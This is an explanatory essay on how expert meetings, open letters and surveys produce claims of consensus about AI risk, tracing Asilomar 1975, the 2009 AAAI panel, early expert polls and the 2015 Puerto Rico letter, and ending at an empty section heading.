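# How expert meetings, open letters and joint statements shape claims of consensus about AI risk

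## What a claim of expert consensus is and how a meeting produces one

A consensus claim is a public assertion that experts in a field agree on something. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), such claims often concern risk and how to respond to it, for example that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, that companies should slow its development, or that some kinds of safety research deserve more money. Researchers repeat these claims in papers, legislators in bills, and campaigners in petitions. The claims usually come from a convening, an organised act of gathering experts' agreement, such as a conference, an expert panel, an open letter or a joint statement.

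In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to set standards for work with recombinant DNA. AI researchers later borrowed the format and met at the same venue. An open letter in 2023 asked for a pause in training the largest AI models, and a statement in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at any cognitive work. Over the same years, other researchers instead surveyed people in the field to find out what experts think.

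In May 2026, Singapore hosted the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a two-day meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcome "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document" and reports "a high level of expert agreement" across companies, countries and institutions. The claim has some support, since the participants included academics, officials and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. But they were a small part of a large field, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Judging how far the agreement extends therefore requires looking at how the text was produced.

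### From invitation to citation

The guest list limits what kind of agreement a meeting can produce. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), deals mainly with meetings about catastrophic or existential risk from "misaligned" AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most guests at such a meeting have a technical background in AI, some come from American and some from Chinese institutions, and none officially represents a government. Those are sensible choices for an organiser who wants frank talk between rival countries. But a researcher who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is less likely to be invited and less likely to accept, and the final text will not show that anyone was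 left out or declined.

The agenda further narrows what a meeting can agree on. In Singapore the organisers ruled AI policy out of scope. Two participants who would disagree about whether governments should halt the largest training runs can still agree that someone should study how to test models, and only their agreement is published. An agenda can also take an earlier meeting's conclusions as given. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, joined a three-day meeting in Venice on how to enforce "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier meeting in Beijing had already drawn those lines. The Venice meeting produced a "consensus statement", but because the statement was about enforcement, a reader cannot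 tell from it whether every participant would have drawn the same lines.

Someone also has to write a draft, often before the participants arrive. An eight-person planning committee did this for the first Singapore meeting, in April 2025. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the committee compiled research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review that Bengio chairs, and from the agendas of organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. All participants then received the draft and commented on it over several rounds, in writing and in person. The 2026 text updates the 2025 one, and all eight planners from 2025 sat on the 14-member steering committee that reviewed it. Drafting in advance is reasonable, since a hundred people cannot write a long document from scratch in two days. But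 people who comment on a draft mostly react to what is in it, and the proposals the drafters left out and the comments they rejected are usually not published.

The way a group adopts its text does more than any other step to determine what "consensus" means. Some groups vote under a supermajority rule, adopting a text only if a set share well above half approves it. Others revise the text until no one complains. John Beatty's abstract *Consensus* describes the procedure of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as "less about everyone agreeing, and more about no one openly objecting". People can stay silent because they are convinced, but also because they are indifferent, tired or deferring to a senior colleague, and under a no-objection rule these all count the same. The Singapore process looks closer to this model than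 to a vote. Bengio and colleagues describe rounds of feedback and a text meant to bring together points of broad consensus, and they mention no ballot.

Organisers have some freedom in how they describe a meeting's result. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, reports on discussions in Athens about red lines, on subjects from cyberattacks to autonomous weapons. The organisation said that its recommendations "do not represent full consensus among participants" and were ideas that had "gathered notable support". This wording leaves unclear how much support counted as notable, but it is more informative than "consensus" alone because it shows that some participants disagreed or held back.

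Signing an open letter means assenting to its text, but the Singapore lists of contributors name people who attended and took part in the process. In 2025 Song and colleagues added that the contributors' views were their own and not necessarily those of their employers. A later reader can easily mistake a list of attendees for a list of endorsers. Lists of names also leave out people who read the text and declined, and they don't show who signed despite a reservation about one clause.

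Reporting tends to drop whatever qualifications remain. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not compare the sizes of these risks. Yet the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, headlined its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The campaign group ControlAI attributes to experts the view that the risk is "on par with nuclear war" in the headline of *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, just above the sentence they signed.

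Once someone cites the claim, others can repeat the altered wording without the original. Canadian members of parliament have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which repeats "on par with nuclear war". In Britain the group asks parliamentarians to sign a text that keeps closer to the 2023 sentence, and by May 2026 it reported 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. In both countries the experts' signatures now support the parliamentarians' signatures, so a person who treats the parliamentarians as further evidence about AI is counting the same experts twice.

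Legislation can blur who the experts are. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), US senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt the building of data centres for AI, states as a finding of Congress that "leading experts and industry leaders" have warned of catastrophic consequences. The draft lists ten people in support, and introduces all of them except Hinton as the head of a company or by the size of their fortune. A second finding, again about "leading experts", draws on the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely. If a legislature adopted that condition, some official would have to decide what counts as a consensus.

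### Why a count of signatures has no denominator

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and 40% of them hold some view about AI. An organiser who wants to publicise the view reaches 1,600 of these 4,000 people, and half of them sign, so the letter appears with 800 names. Now suppose only 10% hold the view. They are well connected, so the organiser reaches all 1,000, and they feel strongly, so 80% sign and the letter again appears with 800 names.

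| | Common view | Rare view |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Researchers who hold the view | 4,000 (40%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Holders whom the organiser reaches | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Share of those reached who sign | 50% | 80% |
| Signatures | 800 | 800 |

The number of signatures on a letter is S = N × p × r × s, where N is the size of the field, p is the share of the field who hold the view, r is the share of those holders whom the organiser reaches, and s is the share of those reached who sign. An outsider can count S and estimate N. If S is 8% of N, then p × r × s = 0.08. Since r and s cannot exceed 1, p must be at least 8%, but the count does not show how much higher it is. Even this minimum assumes that every signatory belongs to the field and believes the text. Organisers could help by publishing how many people they approached and how many refused, but those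 figures would still cover only the people they chose to approach.

A survey starts with a sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw the people they contact, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year. The frame determines which population the figures concern, and the response rate is the share of people contacted who answer. Researchers choose the frame, and one limited to conference authors leaves out engineers who do not publish and most people who study AI's effects on society.

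Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. In the same field of 10,000, where 40% hold the view, surveyors might send everyone a questionnaire. If 30% of the holders answer but only 10% of the others do, the surveyors get 1,200 replies from holders and 600 from the rest. The response rate is 18%, and two-thirds of the field appears to hold the view. If both groups had answered at the same 18% rate, the survey would have given the correct figure of 40%. A low response rate therefore doesn't prove bias, but it allows for it, and surveyors can calculate the largest possible bias by assuming that everyone who didn't answer holds the view, or that none of them do.

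The wording of a letter or survey question can change who signs or how people answer, even when their beliefs stay the same. This is called a framing effect. A researcher might sign a sentence that makes extinction risk a priority but refuse one that ranks it level with nuclear war, without changing their mind about the risk. Surveyors can measure the effect by randomly giving each half of the sample a different version of a question. The organisers of a letter can't measure it this way because they circulate one final wording and see only who signed it.

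A survey can also show how many experts disagree, how many are unsure, how strongly they lean and whether opinion has shifted since an earlier survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. A letter could show that more than half of the field held a view only if more than half of the field signed it. The survey figure still describes only the researchers who answered, and how well it represents the field depends on the list they were drawn from and the response rate.

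Unlike an anonymous survey answer, a signature on an open letter commits a named person, whom colleagues, employers and journalists can later hold to it. Readers can also look up who the signatories are and what they stand to gain. A published list creates common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too. Without it, researchers who worry in private may keep quiet because each believes that colleagues would find the worry eccentric. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make the number of worried experts visible. It hardly matters for this aim whether 800 signatories stand for 4,000 people or for 1,000, because a worried researcher needs only to see that 800 respectable colleagues have spoken up.

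### The dispute over seeking consensus

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty 2006), a study in the philosophy of science, examines a group of scientists who had to determine the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, a technically hard question with heavy political consequences. The scientists could try to reach a consensus, or they could report accurately how much they disagreed and about what. The study considers how concern for their credibility and authority as experts influenced their choice. Experts can mask disagreement without lying, because a member can accept a position as the group's without believing all of it. Outsiders then read joint acceptance as shared belief.

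The harm falls on whoever has to act on the advice. *On Masks and Masking*, a conference paper on the COVID-19 pandemic, applies Beatty's idea to school closures. Some people feared that the public would stop following recommendations if it heard that some groups faced little risk, which led to too much emphasis on the danger to children. Decision-makers therefore lacked information they needed to judge which risks were reasonable to take.

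Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, describes a case where consensus made a warning too weak. The scientists who compiled the IPCC's fourth assessment could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out. Later observations were well above the projection. Dang argues that a group looking for something everyone can accept drifts towards a lowest common denominator, and that the extreme findings it drops may be the important ones. The case shows that a consensus procedure can also understate a risk, although critics of AI statements usually suspect exaggeration, and that outsiders cannot tell from the agreed text alone which way the procedure has erred.

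There is still a good case for seeking consensus. A government that asks what dose of radiation is acceptable needs an answer it can use. When people with different starting points and different evidence come to agree, their agreement is some reason to believe them, and Dang accepts that building consensus can help a group find its most robust evidence. Dang also cites research in which even modest amounts of scientific disagreement undermined public support for environmental policy. That finding is a reason to seek consensus, but it also gives experts a motive to hide disagreement in order to persuade the public, which is the behaviour that worries Beatty.

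As a compromise, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed dissenting members of its consensus panels to add a minority report, much as US Supreme Court justices publish dissents. From 1977 to 2013, these panels judged the evidence on contested medical questions, such as how to prevent Alzheimer's disease or manage hepatitis B. They produced more than 160 consensus reports but, by Dang's count, only three minority reports.

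Three dissents in 160 reports could mean that the panels really agreed, or that the pressure to agree was so strong that the right to dissent meant little. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose book *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015) begins its history of medical method with these panels, doubted that they added much to knowledge, partly because they tended to meet after specialists had already made up their minds. If she is right, so few dissents are unsurprising, and the panels were mostly announcing agreements that they had not produced. In a review of the book, Wilde highlights another of its theses, that medical researchers rely on several methods at once and that this mix of methods best explains the long controversy over breast-cancer screening. A panel is then one source of evidence among several. In *Scientific consensus is not truth*, Solomon still treats expert opinion as a valuable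 but fallible guide, and she advises lay people to examine how the experts reached their consensus.

Dang would go further and have scientific groups publish a minority report alongside the majority's whenever they cannot agree. One collaboration of psychologists, which tested whether smiling makes people feel happier, planned for this from the start because it had recruited both believers and sceptics. The disagreements turned out to be small enough to fit into the main paper, but the organisers found that the plan still helped because members knew they would get credit for their work even if they dissented. Conveners of AI statements could easily do the same, although a one-sentence letter with a dissent attached would be a much weaker signal.

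The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for agreement on a conclusion among people who hold it for different reasons. Judges with incompatible theories of the constitution, for example, can still agree on who should win a case. Sunstein argues that courts and societies could hardly function without such agreements. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They saw a field split between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about far more capable systems in the future. They proposed that the two camps could set aside their theoretical disagreement where it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For instance, both might support norms of caution in publishing research that others could misuse, one camp because it fears disinformation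 and crime, and the other because it fears the eventual open release of advanced systems.

Stix and Maas's argument depends on a stated assumption that policymakers listen more to a united front than to scattered groups. They support it with two historical cases. They think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to shape policy when they fell into a public feud in the early 2000s. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, by contrast, kept to a few concrete goals and helped create the conditions for the 1972 treaty. These cases make the assumption plausible but do not test it, because Stix and Maas chose them as illustrations and did not look for united groups that failed.

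Stix and Maas warn that a hasty agreement on one policy may cut short the conversation that would have led both camps to prefer another. If the wording is careless, an agreement may also settle on a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement. They therefore want such agreements tied to specific policies.

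Sunstein's idea and Beatty's complaint can be reconciled on this point. People who back the same policy for different reasons mask no disagreement as long as everyone describes the result as support for a policy. Disagreement is masked when someone later cites their names as proof that they share a belief about the risk. And because nobody has written down the separate reasons, as Stix and Maas also warn, it is hard to predict which new question will end the agreement.

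## Two meetings at Asilomar and the first polls on machine intelligence, 1975 to 2013

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety rules but not on how dangerous their experiments were. They worked with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and many feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting a "near-mythic" precedent for scientists who want to govern themselves and keep the public's trust. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2009 and 2017.

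### Recombinant DNA, 1975

Two smaller gatherings led to the conference. In June 1973, specialists at a summer meeting on nucleic acids heard that a new enzyme could splice together DNA from different sources. Those still present on the last morning voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had put off an experiment after a colleague objected. Berg picked six people for a one-day meeting in April 1974. The group asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment and called for an international conference early the next year.

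Berg chaired the organising committee, with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. He asked others for suggestions, but the final invitation list was his own, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) says the committee invited people the session chairmen had chosen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. It counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media, although Fredrickson lists only 16 journalists. The journalists had to promise to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

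Most of the people judging the risk therefore had a professional interest in continuing the work. They also understood it best, and many had already stopped some of their own experiments voluntarily. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, by the historian Cobb (2025), examines who was missing. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned successfully against biological weapons, did not attend, and Cobb found no sign that anyone had considered inviting him. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, joined the organising committee but took no part in its work and missed the conference. He blamed illness, but a colleague later recalled him saying he thought "the whole damn thing was wrong". Cobb suggests that Jerne's presence might have made agreement harder to reach.

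The radical group Science for the People also had no member at the meeting. In an open letter, it said that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies of the letter on the third day, but the participants never formally discussed it. Brenner later said most people read it and threw it away.

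In his opening remarks, Baltimore said that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. The working group on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, had already drafted a passage calling for an international treaty against genetically altered microbes for military use. The organisers left it out of the closing statement. When participants asked why, Baltimore said that opinion at the meeting was split, because a number of people saw the issue as a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry.

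Berg then proposed a statement that some experiments should not be done at all with existing containment, and the room accepted it with only a few dissenters. People who wanted a treaty against weapons and people who cared most about free inquiry could both accept this statement. A later reader could not tell from it that they had disagreed, or that anyone had raised the subject of weapons. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons with the new technique.

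GMWatch, a campaign site critical of genetic modification, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the organisers also excluded "human genetic intervention" and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, in Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, add that the participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. They see the long and bitter dispute over genetically modified crops as reopening the questions left out in 1975.

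The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible. An anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025 drew about 300 people and covered far more topics. According to a news report that the virologist Wain-Hobson discusses in *Spineless. Again*, the participants agreed on limits for biological weapons and for "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, but reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, AI or several other subjects. Richard Roberts, who had attended in 1975, felt that the meeting lacked a clear agenda. The historian Susan Wright, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, explains the 1975 agenda less charitably. In her view, the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the conference was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH, the main funder, would develop voluntary controls.

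### How the biologists adopted their statement

Three working groups brought draft recommendations to the conference. In the group on animal viruses, all but one member signed a page saying that most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky cancer viruses. The exception, NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, attached a minority report. He wanted researchers to wait until they had DNA carriers that, at least in theory, could not survive outside the laboratory. A day later the group issued a unanimous amended report that backed such "biological containment" for many experiments, alongside physical barriers. Brenner had also been pressing for biological containment, so Lewis's dissent may not have been decisive.

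The organisers put some pressure on the participants to agree. Baltimore told them on the first morning that if they could not reach consensus, there was no one else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the liability they might face, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had started.

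The organising committee wrote the closing statement that night. Participants received it the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred something more informal. Brenner then asked the room to react to a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." So many hands went up that Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. The details were harder to agree on, and one participant shouted that his working group's statement had "been prostituted".

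As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked everyone in favour of the whole provisional statement to raise their hands. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory had helped to develop the technique, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. By one count, "somewhere about four hands" went up against it. Fredrickson identifies five people who voted no or later said they had: Cohen, James Watson, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Lederberg had said he worried that the recommendations might become legislation. Watson had helped to call the pause in 1974, but now wanted it to end without the kind of restrictions the plasmid group proposed. So at least some opponents thought the statement too strict, which a count of votes could not have shown.

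The organisers published a slightly different text from the one the participants had voted on. According to Berg and colleagues' report to the Academy, the participants agreed that the committee would redraft the statement to reflect the discussion, the votes and any views sent in afterwards. The committee also dropped a section that the meeting had never discussed. In the version printed in *Science* that June, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the participants "agreed" that most of the work should proceed with safeguards. They acknowledged that assessments of the risk might differ, but gave no vote count and named no objectors.

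Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with matching precautions. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers and specially weakened organisms. The scientists agreed to postpone some work, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The agreement was unusually specific, so a laboratory could check whether it was complying.

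An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, before the organisers had redrafted it. Fredrickson reports that the rules were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978, and Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the resulting safety protocols are still in force in the United States. But Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Towns, states and Congress debated their own restrictions for years. The biologists had agreed on how to run a laboratory, but people who had not been at Asilomar still wanted to decide what the research was for.

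### The AAAI panel, 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for the field. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. They include Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked the panel to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

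The members discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that Asilomar was chosen because it was a fabulous setting for reflection and because it recalled the biologists' sense of social responsibility. They also hoped to write a report as crisp as the one from 1975. But they stressed that the circumstances were very different, since the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough and were in the middle of a moratorium, while AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

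The panel worked in three subgroups. One considered short-term problems, such as protecting privacy, building systems that could explain their reasoning, and stopping criminals or hostile governments from using AI to build better malware. Another dealt with law and ethics, including who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a harmful mistake and what happens when machines imitate emotions. The third, on "pace, concerns, control", considered fears that AI could escape human control.

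This third subgroup reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, the hypothetical result of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested that AI researchers tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists felt comfortable. The panel thus used its authority to reassure people about some of the dangers that many prominent researchers warned of in 2023.

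Despite the scepticism, some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and to work out how likely its different versions were. Members also shared a sense that it would be useful to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Even a member who thought catastrophe very unlikely could support that research, because ordinary software also fails.

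The interim report has the same weakness as a signed warning when used as evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2009. Horvitz chose to set up the panel, its members were established AI researchers, and the chairs did not report a vote or say how many members were sceptical. The chairs used Ray Kurzweil's writings as their main example of utopian expectations, but he was not a member. The panel may well have been typical of the field, but readers cannot check this from the report.

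Horvitz and Selman called their document interim because the final report had not yet appeared. Six of the panel's members had already presented highlights that July in a one-hour session at IJCAI, a large AI conference, whose programme listed the session as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Horvitz (2014) writes in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the long-running project of that name grew out of the panel's work.

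In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but not urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. He now saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception had started to work. In 2022 and 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about an argument that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2009 panel published no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how far opinion moved, but its "overall skepticism" is hard to reconcile with even odds.

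### The first polls

In March 2009, about a week after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, another group of specialists met in Virginia for AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people there and published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades. The respondents disagreed strongly about the timing and even the order of particular milestones, such as a machine passing the Turing test by conversing like a human.

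The AAAI panel and the AGI-09 poll addressed different questions, since someone can expect human-level AI by 2050 and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. They also drew on very different parts of the field. People who travel to a conference on general intelligence usually think the subject is promising, and many have committed their careers to it. A poll of 21 such people shows what some enthusiasts thought and how much they differed, but it is little evidence of what other AI researchers thought.

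The *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) had a similar problem, because Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled people at the institute's own conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. They called the poll informal. Thirty-five people answered, and the median respondent saw a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150.

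In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years of the field. Organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. The Oxford poll came five years later and its question was not identical, but the results differ enough to suggest that the choice of conference mattered a great deal.

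Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to overcome this by polling four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised. The second had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence and its risks. The third was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

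Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person. In later surveys, the research group AI Impacts used the same phrase to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a more demanding standard. Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years, and how likely various long-run outcomes for humanity were, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

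| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
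| Greek Association for AI | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All four pooled | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The groups differed by only ten years in their median estimates of timing, but they disagreed much more on what would come next. The median chance of superintelligence within 30 years was 90% in the general-intelligence group and 50% among the most-cited authors. The average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, described in the question as an existential catastrophe, was 24% in the first group and 8% in the second.

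In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote that "experts" put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The pooled figure was 31%, and it depends heavily on who replied. The two groups recruited through specialist conferences made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who answered. If the people who did not answer shared the views of those in their group who did, the figure for everyone invited would be about 25%. Among the most-cited authors alone, the figure was about one in five.

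None of these figures is correct for the whole field. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 88 people from one conference, 111 from two others, 250 Greek researchers and 100 highly cited authors. Together these groups don't represent AI researchers in general, so the pooled answer describes only the people who replied. The separate rows for each group are more useful. All four groups gave a substantial probability to a bad outcome, including the two that were not recruited through specialist meetings.

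Each group's average also depends on who chose to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased and that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Other sceptics may have declined without explaining why. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 71 did not reply. If all 71 had put the probability of a bad outcome at zero, the group's average would have been 6% instead of 21%. If they had all put it at 100%, the average would have been 77%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone cannot show where between them the true average lies.

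The dates also leave out some doubters who did reply. Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" but excluded those answers from the medians. When asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents, about one in six, chose "never". The pooled median for that question, 2075, therefore comes only from respondents who thought the probability would eventually reach 90%.

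## From the Puerto Rico meeting to the Asilomar AI Principles, 2015 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom had found that enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence and the most-cited authors in AI expected quite different things to follow human-level AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought both kinds of people together in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the institute in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

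### The Puerto Rico meeting and its letter

Eleven people planned the meeting, which ran from 2 to 5 January. They included all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel in 2009, were also on the committee. The Future of Life Institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in the caption to a group photograph. They include AAAI's president Tom Dietterich, Google's general counsel, several economists and Elon Musk. Bostrom also attended, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that superintelligence could be catastrophic. The guests were more varied than the AAAI panel, although the organisers had still chosen all of them.

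The organisers admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, which they took to mean that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, they did not make the meeting public until it was over. Journalists at the 1975 meeting could report who had objected to what, though only after it ended. After Puerto Rico, the public got a programme, some slides and an open letter. The programme lists Selman as a speaker alongside Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Selman's panel had recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, so the organisers had at least scheduled a disagreement.

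The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), makes a mild claim of consensus. It reports "a broad consensus" that the field is making steady progress and will probably affect people's lives more and more. The signatories recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or a timeline.

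Tegmark explained the thinking behind this approach in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), where he wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". People who disagree about whether machines will ever surpass humans can still agree that somebody should study how to make software reliable. The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published under the same title. They said the topics were examples and the list was by no means exhaustive. The topics ranged from economics and law to computer security, so a signatory could care about one and ignore the rest.

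Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the letter, but so did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Both men publicly doubted that superintelligence was a danger worth worrying about soon. The letter was an incompletely theorised agreement in Sunstein's sense. Because it took no position on the question that divided the signatories, nobody had to hide a disagreement to sign it, but it also could not serve as evidence about that question.

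The number of signatures grew quickly. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported more than 70. Tallinn also co-founded CSER, which helped to pay for the meeting. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) mentioned hundreds of researchers. An AI newsletter, the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), counted over 6,000, called the letter "rather modest" and noted that anyone could sign it online. The total is now 11,251. Because signing required no expertise, the first 70 names are better evidence about AI researchers than the roughly 11,000 added later. Those 70 included AAAI's president, Microsoft's research director and the founders of DeepMind. A nervous graduate student could see from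 their support that working on AI safety would not end a career.

Some outsiders still took the concern for alarmism, and critics attributed stronger beliefs to people associated with the open letter than its careful wording expressed. In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark (2015) argued in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* that attending to the risks of powerful technologies was "not Luddism, but common sense".

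### The grants

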